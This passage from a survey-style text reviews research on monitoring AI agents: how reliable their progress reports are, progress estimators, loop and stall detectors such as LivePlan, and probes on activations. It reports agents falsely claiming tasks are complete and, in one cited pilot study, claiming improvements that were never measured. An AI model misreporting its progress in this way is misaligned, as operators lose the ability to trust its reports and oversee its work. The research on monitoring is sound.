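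Models also favour easy subgoals when they choose actions. The researchers collected 116 states in which an agent stood at the destination with an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions towards the missing step. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, these figures changed to 2.5% and 77.6%. JEV could therefore identify the missing step, but it favoured the easier subgoal when the goal included both. A general reminder to consider dependencies changed the success rates of six models by −2.8 to +5.2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model an ordered list of subgoals instead.

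The wording of the question also affects JEV's scores. The researchers showed JEV 462 complete runs and asked, for each action, either whether the task would succeed or whether the action had helped. For the question about success, scores averaged 0.63 for actions that completed a subgoal and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. For the question about help, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. When JEV can see how a run ends, the answer about success is the same at every step. Asking whether each action helped is therefore better for reviewing a finished run, and the resulting scores also work as a training reward.

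### Asking the agent how far it has come

Many agents have no separate estimate of progress and rely on the acting model's output to tell whether work remains. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used frameworks for building agents and found that 13 use a signal from the model to determine when to stop. In one run the paper describes, a model had to restore a customer's internet connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The model marked the task as done when the speed was 27.5, and the software stopped.

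They first tested progress reports in τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. They told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four tags to show whether it needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. They found the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. The state does not distinguish the first two tags, so they accepted either before the first action. The table shows the percentage of correct reports from four successive OpenAI models on telecom tasks.

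| | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| gpt-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| gpt-6-astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

The results in the last two rows exclude the effect of extra formatting that these models put around their replies. When that formatting was left in, the program that read the tags rejected every report from gpt-6-astra, so a progress report can be correct but unusable by the software that depends on it.

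When the older models were wrong, they usually named a stage the task had already passed. The newest models were accurate in the middle of a task but tended not to report completion. In 42 cases where the environment showed a finished task but the customer had not yet confirmed it, gpt-6-astra never reported completion. It may have been waiting for the customer, which would be sensible in a real conversation, but the experiment can't establish why. Reporting completion late adds a few steps, while reporting it too early can end the task before it is finished.

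Natural conversations don't cover every stage equally, so Wang, Wang and Wu built StageIF, a controlled test with 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support. In one, the user wants to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. Each scenario has five fixed conversation histories, and the model writes only the next reply to each. It should report a stage in four of these replies and call a tool without reporting a stage in the fifth.

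The researchers fix the correct answer before they read the model's reply. A program uses only the recorded state of the task to determine whether a report is due and which stage is correct. That state includes which tools have succeeded, whether the required information is complete, whether the user has confirmed, and which steps remain. For example, if a meeting has moved but nobody has notified the participants, the correct report is that something has changed and work remains. A second program then reads the model's reply and compares it with the correct answer, so the reply cannot influence that answer. To check the scoring, the researchers tested it on blank replies and replies with inverted values, and the success scores collapsed as they should.

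The table gives the percentage of correct reports for the seven models in the main test.

| | Waiting for the user | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 67.6 |
| Lowest model | 21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.4 |
| Highest model | 83.5 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 97.9 |

Reports failed mostly where the model could act. Usually the model left out the report or called the next tool instead, and few of the failures were wrong estimates. Putting the true stage in the prompt barely helped. When asked about the stage in a separate request, in cases where the report was missing, the model chose the correct one 98% of the time, although the correct answer was the same in all these cases. StageIF therefore mainly shows that models fail to deliver reports, while τ²-bench provides better evidence that they misjudge the stage. When asked again in 820 cases where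 it had wrongly reported completion, a model gave the same wrong answer every time.

The models' progress reports also changed when the status of the task had not. In one experiment, the first of two steps was done and the second was still open. The researchers removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of replies. Some models may have meant that nothing was left for them to do, but software that reads the report would still close an unfinished task. A follow-up experiment tested the two changes separately, and each made false reports more common.

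Wang, Wang and Wu also cite a pilot study by Park and Choi (2026) in which an agent working in a long loop claimed an improvement in every cycle, though most cycles showed no measured gain.

### Why the latest observation is not enough

A progress estimate can also come from a separate model trained for the purpose. Robotics researchers have built several such models, which watch a video of a robot and estimate how much of the task it has done. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, tested five of them on 120 recordings of tasks in which the current frame does not determine progress. In one task, a robot must move each of several red blocks to a green mat and back to where it came from, one at a time, from left to right. This task requires three kinds of context:

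- *State recall* concerns facts that are no longer visible. While the robot carries a block back, the frame does not show where the block started.
- *Sequence tracking* concerns the position in a fixed order. When the middle block is moving, the frame does not show whether the left block has completed its round trip.
- *Recurrence disambiguation* concerns moments that look alike. The frames just before and just after the robot puts a block down are almost identical.

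If a model lacks the context to tell two stages of a task apart, there is a limit to how accurate its progress estimates can be. Suppose a robot has to press a button eight times, and the camera frames after the second and sixth presses look the same. True progress is 25% after the second press and 75% after the sixth. A model given only the current frame must produce the same estimate for both, so its average error across the two is at least 25 percentage points.

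Without context, the five models' progress estimates were off by an average of 15.6 to 31.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100, even though some of them could read the entire history. Replacing the overall instruction with one for the current subtask that included the missing facts reduced the error by 77% to 82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points.

This improvement is an upper limit on what context can do in practice, because the researchers wrote the context by hand, marked where each subtask began and ended, and placed each estimate at the true position of its subtask. The recordings have 4.6 subtasks on average, so each subtask covers about 22 points of the scale. If progress within subtasks is steady, an estimator that knew the current subtask and always guessed its midpoint would be off by only 5 or 6 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing the current subtask. When each estimate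 started from the model's own estimate for the end of the previous subtask, the error fell by only 7% to 70%, depending on the model.

Zhang and colleagues then automated the work in a system they call ProgressCompass. A general vision-language model, which reads both images and text, generates a description of the current step and of what the frames should show when it is finished. The progress model scores only the frames since that step began. The system moves to the next step only after a second vision-language model confirms that result. If the robot is on step k of K and has completed a fraction p of it, total progress is (k − 1 + p)/K. For example, total progress is 50% when the robot is halfway through the third of five steps.

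This system used the same progress model but reduced the average error from 25.4 to 9.3 points. When the checking model did not receive the stated result, the error rose to 17.5 points, and the number of recordings that got stuck on an unverified step rose from 7 to 40.

### Tying progress to verified events

A model's estimate of progress can rise smoothly while the robot does the wrong thing. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, showed this with 500 simulated recordings of a robot moving one of two objects. They paired each recording with the correct instruction and with an instruction to move the other object, which the robot never approached. RoboMeter, the progress model inside ProgressCompass, ordered the frames almost perfectly under the correct instruction, but under the wrong one its estimate still rose 76% of the time on average.

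The Agentic Reward System (ARS) changes its progress estimate only on the basis of events. A first agent inspects the recording and proposes a timeline of events, citing frames for each. A second agent with a fresh context receives the timeline and must look at the frames again before it can confirm an event. The software requires its evidence to include frames from before, during and after the event. If the second agent changes an event it has confirmed, it must check and confirm the event again. The second agent then draws the progress curve from the confirmed events, giving no extra credit for failed attempts and lowering progress when the robot undoes something. Under the wrong instructions, the ARS estimate was rising only 8% of the time.

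One recording shows a robot that has to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it. The robot turns the stove on, accidentally turns it off again, and then places the pot on the cold burner. A checklist that never unticks an item would show both subgoals complete. ARS lowered its progress estimate when the burner went off and raised it again when the robot placed the pot. The timing was still inexact after its checks. The first agent placed the start of the knob turn at frame 95, the second moved it to frame 46, and a person put it at frame 56.

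Verification seems to work better in a fresh context. Hu and colleagues used the progress estimates to choose which parts of recorded runs to train a robot on. The trained robot completed 52.3% of tasks when ARS did no verification, 51.8% when one agent verified its own timeline in the same context, and 57.9% when a second agent verified it in a fresh one. However, ARS works on finished recordings, so it can use later frames to determine what happened earlier. During a run, an agent would have to mark an unclear event as unconfirmed and return to it later.

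### What to record

Progress can be checked only if the record connects each claim to an observation. The booking agent's record might look like this after 12 steps.

| Subgoal | Result that would prove it | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter route and date | Form shows Lisbon, Copenhagen and 14 May | Page after step 4 | Confirmed |
| Select a direct flight | Summary shows that flight and no stops | Page after step 7 | Undone at step 9, when the page reloaded |
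| Enter passenger details | Summary shows the name the user gave | Page after step 11 | Confirmed |
| Pay, after all of the above | Airline lists a paid booking | None | Agent reported "done" at step 12 |

Before the agent acts, it or its harness should write down what will count as proof of progress, so the agent cannot adjust the standard to fit the result. The record should include the order of the subgoals, a count of any repeated actions, and facts the agent won't be able to see later, such as the original contents of a file it is about to edit. The record must also allow a confirmed item to go back to unconfirmed. If the builder also uses value estimates, the record should include each one with its step number, so the builder can check them against the outcomes of many runs.

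The record should list the agent's own report as a claim, separate from the evidence, and mark a missing report as missing. Wang, Wang and Wu found that OpenHands, a widely used framework for coding agents, marks a run as finished whenever the model replies with text and no tool call, although it has a separate status for runs that are stuck. In their test with running agents, a rule that relied on the model's reports ended 22.7% of runs because a report was missing and 1.6% because the model declared the task complete too early.

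Software that can read the state of the task should use it to decide whether the agent may stop. Agents under such a rule completed 81.1% of tasks in the same test, compared with 40.8% under the rule that relied on reports. But the software also told agents that stopped early to carry on and use default values for anything missing. Without permission to use defaults, they again completed only 40.8%, and most of the other runs stalled.

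## Noticing loops, stalls and skipped stages

A monitor needs information about the task, such as which subgoals remain, to estimate progress. It can detect some kinds of trouble with much less information. An agent that keeps repeating itself or skips a normal stage of the work is often in difficulty, whatever its goal.

### The B-brain

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky imagined a mind divided into two parts. The *A-brain* senses and acts on the outside world. The *B-brain* can only observe and influence the A-brain. It may not know what the A-brain is trying to do, but it can learn to recognise when the A-brain is stuck in a loop and try a simple remedy, such as suppressing whichever part keeps repeating. Minsky compared the B-brain to a management consultant who can assess a client's strategy without understanding the details of the client's profession.

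Minsky also saw that adding up a long column of numbers looks like a loop to a B-brain, which might interrupt it for no good reason.

The simplest B-brain for a modern agent is a counter in the harness that counts repeated tool calls. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) adds a reminder when an agent calls the same tool five times in a row with identical arguments. Reading the next part of a long file resets the count because the arguments change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar detector that reacts within three repetitions. The developers added it after agents kept trying to read files that did not exist, a problem that step limits were too coarse to catch.

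Such detectors usually come with other changes, so it is hard to tell how much they help. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a package that responds to stalled work with fixed messages, shortens old tool results and prevents some common command problems. When the model could read only a small amount of text at once, the package raised the number of coding tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With ample space for text, the agent solved 102 tasks without the package and 101 with it. This suggests most of the benefit came from saving space, but Lewis did not test the detector separately.

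### How LivePlan describes a run

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor for coding agents that fix reported bugs. LivePlan can detect when an agent alternates between two actions or never tests its work. A counter of identical calls misses both problems. LivePlan uses two descriptions of a run from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

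One way to describe an agent's run is as a graph. Each distinct action, meaning a command with its arguments, is a point, and an arrow runs from each action to the next. If the agent repeats an action, the arrow leads back to an existing point and is called a *back edge*. LivePlan adds the agent's written reasoning to the graph in the same way, so it can also detect repeated thoughts.

The other description is a string of letters, each giving the phase of one step. The phases are navigating the code to find the bug (N), reproducing the bug (R), patching the code (P) and validating the patch with tests (V). For example, three searches followed by two edits and a test are written as NNNPPV.

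LivePlan has ten rules, which fall into four groups.

| Alarm | Pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped stage | The agent edits before looking for the bug, finishes without a patch, or submits without a test | Block the action |
| Oscillation | The agent repeats a cycle of actions or thoughts | Block the action |
| Long stagnation | The agent spends more than seven steps in a row in one phase | Give advice |
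| Repeated action | The agent takes an action it has taken before | Give advice |

The rules about skipped stages have some independent support, since *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that following the prescribed plan helped every coding agent it tested fix more bugs. When an agent stagnates, the monitor only gives advice, because a long search may be necessary. The researchers chose the limit of seven steps after looking at runs without a monitor. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in failed ones.

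When the agent proposes an action, LivePlan provisionally adds it to the graph and the string, then checks the rules before the action runs. If a rule raises an alarm, LivePlan selects a fixed message for that type of problem. It also consults a second language model, the *adviser*, if the agent has completed at least five steps since the last consultation. The adviser reads the bug report, the steps since the last alarm, the previous advice and the fixed message, then recommends a next step. If the alarm is blocking, the harness discards the action and gives the agent the advice. After five blocks in a row, the harness lets the action through so the run can't stall forever.

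Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar program that rejects 29 February, and that proposing the same action a third time counts as oscillation.

| Steps completed | Proposed action | Phase | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | List the project's files | N | None | Runs |
| 1 | Open dates.py | N | None | Runs |
| 2 | Run a script that triggers the bug | R | None | Runs |
| 3 | Replace a line in dates.py | P | None | Runs, but fails because the old text does not match |
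| 4 | Make the same replacement | P | Repeated action | Runs and fails again; fixed message |
| 5 | Make the same replacement | P | Oscillation | Blocked; adviser suggests copying the exact line from the file |
| 5 | Open dates.py | N | Repeated action | Runs; fixed message |
| 6 | Replace the line, now quoted correctly | P | None | Runs |
| 7 | Submit the patch | None | Skipped stage | Blocked; fixed message |
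| 7 | Run the tests | V | None | Runs, and the tests pass |
| 8 | Submit the patch | None | None | Runs |

The final string is NNRPPNPV. Two of the four alarms blocked an action, and the harness consulted the adviser only once. One alarm was false. The agent had good reason to reopen dates.py because the adviser had just suggested it, but the rule checked only whether the agent had opened the file before.

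### Tests on real bugs

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues tested LivePlan on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real bugs and other issues from software projects. Pro is the harder one, and they used only its Python tasks. They compared LivePlan with four alternatives on Pro:

- *No monitor* is the ordinary coding agent.
- *Fixed advice* uses LivePlan's rules and fixed messages but no adviser.
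- *Advice every five steps* removes the rules and has the adviser review the run at regular intervals.
- *Re-planning* uses an earlier system, SAGE, in which the adviser reads a complete run and writes a new plan, and the agent starts again.

The table shows the percentage of Pro tasks solved, with the average cost per task in dollars.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
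| No monitor | 21.8 ($0.05) | 13.2 ($0.78) | 52.5 ($0.24) |
| Re-planning | 18.8 ($0.23) | 18.2 ($1.16) | 50.4 ($0.34) |
| Fixed advice | 25.0 ($0.11) | 18.9 ($0.98) | 54.2 ($0.23) |
| Advice every five steps | 28.8 ($0.12) | 26.1 ($0.84) | 54.5 ($0.32) |
| LivePlan | 34.1 ($0.15) | 28.4 ($1.04) | 58.0 ($0.24) |

On Verified, the researchers compared LivePlan only with no monitor. With LivePlan, success rates rose from 38.2% to 49.4% for DeepSeek-V3, from 37.8% to 48.4% for Gemini and from 74.2% to 79.2% for MiniMax. The rules take a few milliseconds to check, and the adviser cost between one and six cents per task. Most of the extra cost for DeepSeek-V3 on Pro came from the agent itself, whose average run grew from 16 to 30 steps, partly because it could no longer skip testing as easily.

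One run with DeepSeek-V3 shows how the advice can help. Without a monitor, the agent wrote an incomplete patch, then got stuck creating test scripts that failed for unrelated reasons, and it ended at step 55 without a fix. With LivePlan, the monitor raised an alarm for long validation at step 22. The adviser recommended leaving the scripts and returning to the program's main logic, and the agent submitted a correct patch at step 33.

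Self-observation accounts for only part of these gains, because the advisers were stronger models than the agents they advised. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, and MiniMax-M3 advised MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers chose stronger advisers, arguing that an adviser no more capable than the agent would have nothing to add. Fixed advice, the only condition with a monitor and no stronger model, produced gains of 3.2, 5.8 and 1.7 points, between a quarter and two-fifths of LivePlan's gains.

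Even those smaller gains are uncertain. Two runs without a monitor gave different outcomes on 12% to 20% of the Pro tasks, depending on the model. On the tasks where those two runs agreed, fixed advice gained 0.5 points with DeepSeek-V3, 3.8 with Gemini and nothing with MiniMax. LivePlan still gained 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points respectively, so its advantage over no monitor is better supported.

### Separating the judge from the adviser

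Liu, Dehghan and colleagues argue that the same model should not both judge whether a run is in trouble and advise the agent what to do. A model asked for corrective advice may look for something to correct and report a problem that does not exist. Its verdict on the same run can also change from one call to the next, while a rule always gives the same one.

In one reported run, the adviser reviewed the DeepSeek-V3 agent's work every five steps. At step 10, the agent opened the exact code that contained the bug, but the adviser wrongly concluded that the agent had not found it and recommended more searching. By the time the adviser suggested a patch, after step 15, the agent had already decided to finish.

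The results on Pro fit this argument. A *recovery* is a task that the agent failed without a monitor but completed with one, and a *disruption* is the reverse. The table shows each method's totals across the three models, counting only runs in which that method intervened.

| | Recoveries | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Re-planning | 63 | 60 |
| Fixed advice | 68 | 44 |
| Advice every five steps | 99 | 44 |
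| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |

LivePlan did better than regular advice because it caused fewer disruptions, even though it produced slightly fewer recoveries. Each method required a new run, so some of the changes in every row are due to chance.

However, the experiment does not show that separating the two roles caused the difference, because removing the rules also changed other things that could each explain it. The adviser spoke at different times and more often. With MiniMax, it averaged 7.4 interventions per run instead of 1.5. It also lost the hint in the fixed message, and the harness could no longer block actions. The fixed-advice condition judged the run by the same rules as LivePlan but caused as many disruptions as the regular adviser. Judging runs consistently is therefore not enough to prevent harm if the advice is poor. A better test would keep LivePlan's alarms and timing but let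 the adviser reply that nothing is wrong.

LivePlan's advantage over regular advice also shrinks on tasks with consistent outcomes. It solved seven more of these tasks with DeepSeek-V3, five more with MiniMax and only one more with Gemini.

A single model that both judges and advises can still be useful. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind at Meta, where a language model reviews coding agents' runs at regular intervals. In a 15-day trial on half of the traffic, the monitor reduced the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2% and the amount of text processed by 5.3%. A language model judged that 91% of the runs in which the monitor intervened once had recovered, but this is weak evidence of the monitor's effect because there was no comparison group. The researchers noticed that agents sometimes recovered before the advice arrived.

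### Breaking a loop and making progress

An agent can stop looping and still fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested an earlier monitor that used fixed messages on 86 tasks in which a coding agent had repeatedly got into trouble. The share of runs with oscillation fell from 100% to less than 10%, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 9 to about 19. This comparison favours the monitor, because a task counted as solved without it only if the agent succeeded in every repeated run.

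In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much an agent gains from breaking a loop and from getting help afterwards. Their agent used JEV, the decision model from the previous section, to choose actions in three text-based simulations. The harness counted how often JEV had taken each action in each observed state, such as being in a particular place with particular objects in hand. Counting by state avoids some false alarms, since opening a cupboard again is reasonable if its contents have changed. The harness blocked JEV from taking an action a third time in the same state.

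In one version, JEV's next-best option replaced the blocked action. In the other, called LoopRoute, a language model chose the next two actions before JEV took over again. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and the last row gives the average over seven language models.

| | ALFWorld | MapReader (finding objects with a map) | TextWorld (cooking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 77.6 | 39.0 | 54.0 |
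| Next-best option | 88.8 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| LoopRoute | 98.6 | 99.1 | 84.1 |

Blocking repeats helped without a second model, so this part of the gain came from self-observation alone. In MapReader, it cut the number of actions that JEV took for at least the third time in the same state from 5,462 to 42. LoopRoute left 282 such repeats with one of the language models but completed 97% of the tasks instead of 62%, because JEV had needed a useful alternative as well as a reason to stop.

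The loop alarm also helped time the language model's interventions. Yu and colleagues compared LoopRoute with a version in which the model stepped in at random moments and took about the same number of actions. The random version completed 74% of the MapReader tasks and 75% of the cooking tasks, while LoopRoute completed 99% and 86%. Part of the difference may be due to the length of the interventions, which lasted one action each in the random version and longer in LoopRoute.

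If no stronger model is available, telling an agent that it is looping may not help much. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, studied small models that operate a desktop computer. When a message told the agent to change its approach, it still repeated the same action 61.5% of the time. Lee and Choi instead had the same model suggest four possible actions, removed any that continued the loop, and let the model choose from the rest. For the one model that used only this method, the success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8%.

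Their detector uses a rule to flag a possible loop after three similar actions, then has the model check whether the agent is really stuck. When they lowered the threshold to two, success fell to 33.0%, erasing almost all of the gain. They suspect that the detector was interrupting useful repetition. Whether to accept such false alarms depends on how much each correction helps or hurts, which a later section examines.

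### What rules cannot see

An agent can make a new mistake without looping, stalling or skipping a stage. Suppose the agent in the calendar example changes the wrong function, runs a test that does not cover 29 February, and submits the patch. Its string is NRPV and its graph has no back edges, so no rule flags the run. The rule about skipped validation checks only that some test has run. In the labelling scheme that LivePlan extends, running any Python script after an edit counts as validation, even if the script has nothing to do with the bug.

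A single mistake can also end a task before a pattern forms. When GPT-6-Astra assisted JEV in the cooking games, JEV lost 17 of the 100 games, each time after taking an action it could not undo, such as destroying a required ingredient. GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games when it chose every action itself, so it had the necessary ability, but the loop detector did not call on it in time.

A monitor can also flag a long search that is justified. Of the runs without a monitor on SWE-bench Verified, 78% contained at least one of LivePlan's patterns but only about 50% failed, so at least 28% contained a pattern and still succeeded. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 showed more inefficient patterns than weaker models but solved more tasks. In a sample of runs they checked by hand, none of the patterns their program had flagged in the validation phase was a real inefficiency.

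Interrupting such a search can do harm even when the advice is right. In one run with MiniMax-M2.5, LivePlan flagged long navigation at step 14, and the adviser correctly listed all five changes the patch needed. The agent made some of them, later undid one, and submitted an incomplete patch. In the run without the monitor, the agent kept reading until step 24 and then wrote a patch that worked.

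A narrower rule can let an agent explore more. The guard in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) normally reacts only when an agent submits at least three answers in a row without running any code between them. A language model then compares the answers, and the guard ends the run only if they all mean the same thing. The guard therefore does not limit how long an agent can calculate between answers, but it also does not detect when those calculations are making no progress.

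## Using the model's uncertainty and internal activations as warnings

Rules that look for loops or skipped stages will miss a mistake that an agent makes only once. The model's activations at each step, and the probabilities it calculates from them for possible next words, may still show signs of the mistake. The record of the run doesn't include these values, but a monitor can read them before an action takes effect.

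### Probability and entropy

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. The simplest warning sign is a low probability for the chosen token.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the whole distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each token. Entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens each have half. Suppose the booking agent is about to type the departure city.

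| | Lisbon | Copenhagen | Porto | Madrid | Oslo | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.97 bits |
| Distribution 2 | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.77 bits |

Lisbon has the same probability in both rows, so token probability alone can't distinguish them. In the first row, all the remaining probability is on one other city, which suggests that the model may have mixed up the two ends of the route. In the second row, the remaining probability is spread more widely, so the entropy is higher.

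An action usually contains many tokens, so a monitor has to combine their probabilities. *Perplexity* does this by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities and taking the exponential. Its lowest value is 1, which means the model was certain of every token. But an average can hide one doubtful token. If an action has 19 tokens with a probability of 99% each and a one-token city name with a probability of 10%, its perplexity is only 1.13.

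Another method, *self-consistency*, generates the same step several times and measures how often the results agree. If three of four attempts produce the same action, the uncertainty is 25%. This avoids a weakness of token probabilities, which also drop when the model could word the same action in several ways. However, none of these signals detects a mistake the model makes with high confidence. For example, the booking agent's entropy was probably low when it typed "Copenhagen" into the "From" box.

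A monitor can also use a model's estimates of its own accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced two such estimates. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that the answer is correct. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model learns to predict whether it can answer a question before proposing an answer. Larger models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, but P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

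### Training a linear probe

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes on them to detect wrong tool calls. They gave 18 models 750 requests each, and a program checked whether each call was correct. For each call, they saved the activations at its last token, since these can reflect both the request and the call. At any one layer, this gives a list z of thousands of numbers, with a label that is 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a correct one. A linear probe then estimates the chance of an error as

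P(wrong) = σ(w · z + b)

Here w · z multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to the labels for 70% of the calls, with a penalty for large weights. The probe must be tested on the other 30% because, with thousands of weights, it could fit the 525 training examples perfectly even if the activations contained nothing useful.

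Most of the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.80, and the middle and later layers worked best. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for models with 70 billion. The probes also detected types of error that were missing from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. They are most useful for calls with a plausible but wrong value, such as the wrong date, because these calls run without an error message.

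A high score means that a weighted sum of the activations can separate wrong calls from correct ones, but the model may not use this information. The same caveat applies to the probes in *Claim Laundering*.

A probe with a high score may be using information that is also available in the model's written reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a more complex probe to predict whether a model's answer to a maths problem was correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models they tested. A classifier that used only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other, so the activations added a little to what a monitor could learn from the text.

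### Whether models act on these signals

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), probes were better than a model's own behaviour at predicting whether it needed a tool. The researchers built 18 simulated environments with tasks such as arithmetic, looking up facts and tracing a program. They made each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then used a linear probe to predict this label from the model's activations after it had processed the task but before it wrote anything. Trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

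The models still called tools when they didn't need them. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly also reduced calls on hard tasks, where they often needed them. Sun and colleagues therefore used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. On average across the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%.

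They also tried other signals in place of the probe. The table compares them for one model, Qwen3-4B, at settings that led to similar numbers of calls.

| Signal that chose the first sentence | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 84.8% | 0.46 |
| Model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 82.4% | 0.52 |
| Probability of "No" when asked if it can manage without tools | 81.4% | 0.50 |
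| Probability of starting the reply with a tool call | 78.4% | 0.45 |

The title's claim that agents "already know" goes slightly too far, because the probe learned from 900 labelled examples which tasks the model would fail, and the model had no such feedback when it chose. But the lack of feedback can't fully explain the model's choices. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same 900 tasks, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, but only one model made fewer calls.

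*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models act on doubts about their own answers. The battery contains 524 items in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five areas, the model answers a question, then decides whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it is correct. The main measure is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of correct answers withdrawn. For example, a model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones scores 40 points, and a model that withdraws both at the same rate scores 0.

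Of the 20 models, eight scored 21 points or more, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39.4. Five others kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers even though nearly all of them were correct. The most accurate models were not the best at withdrawing mistakes. Excluding R1, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for withdrawing mistakes. On six trick questions, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, and they kept and bet on all of those answers.

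Cacioli interprets the five confident models as monitoring without control, in Nelson and Narens's terms. But the test records only the models' decisions, so these models may not have been monitoring their answers at all.

In the sixth area, the model chooses before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn at most half, or decline and receive a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers but doesn't adjust its strategy in advance. A simpler explanation may be that the model had little reason to ask for hints. Its average score was 0.91 out of 1, and under these rules answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

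The scores are also rough, because each model was tested on each item only once. Moving the cut-offs between profiles by 5 points would reclassify about half of the models.

### Ending hopeless runs early

An early warning that a whole run will fail would let the harness stop it and save the remaining compute. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with three small models in WebShop and in TextCraft, a text game about making objects from recipes. They recorded 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. For each of the first six steps, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the agent's action to predict whether the run would fail.

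In TextCraft, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B after a single step. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first step to 0.90 after the third, while the probes for Llama-3.2-3B were near chance for the first two steps. A classifier that used only behaviour, such as error messages and output length, was generally barely better than chance after the first step.

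A check can also stop a run that would have succeeded, and this risk builds up because a good run has to pass all six checks. If two checks each let through 98% of good runs, 98% survive both when the checks stop the same runs, but only 96% survive when they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore control the share of good runs that survive the whole series of checks, which they call a *cascade*.

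They first set a minimum share of successful runs that each check must let through, such as 95%. A check stops a run if its predicted risk of failure is above a threshold, which they set as low as this minimum allows. To allow for luck in a small sample, they require 95% confidence that the true share meets the minimum. With only 40 successful runs, even if a check stopped none of them, they could be confident only that it lets through at least 92.8%. A check with a 95% minimum would therefore have to stay off.

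Each of the six checks has six possible minimums, which gives 46,656 combinations. The researchers simulate all of them on a separate set of tasks. They keep the combinations in which the share of good runs that survive is at least 2 points above the overall target, then choose the one that saves the most computation. If no combination qualifies, the cascade stops no runs. The table shows how much of the text generation the cascade avoided on a third set of tasks.

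| | One check, 90% target | Cascade, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

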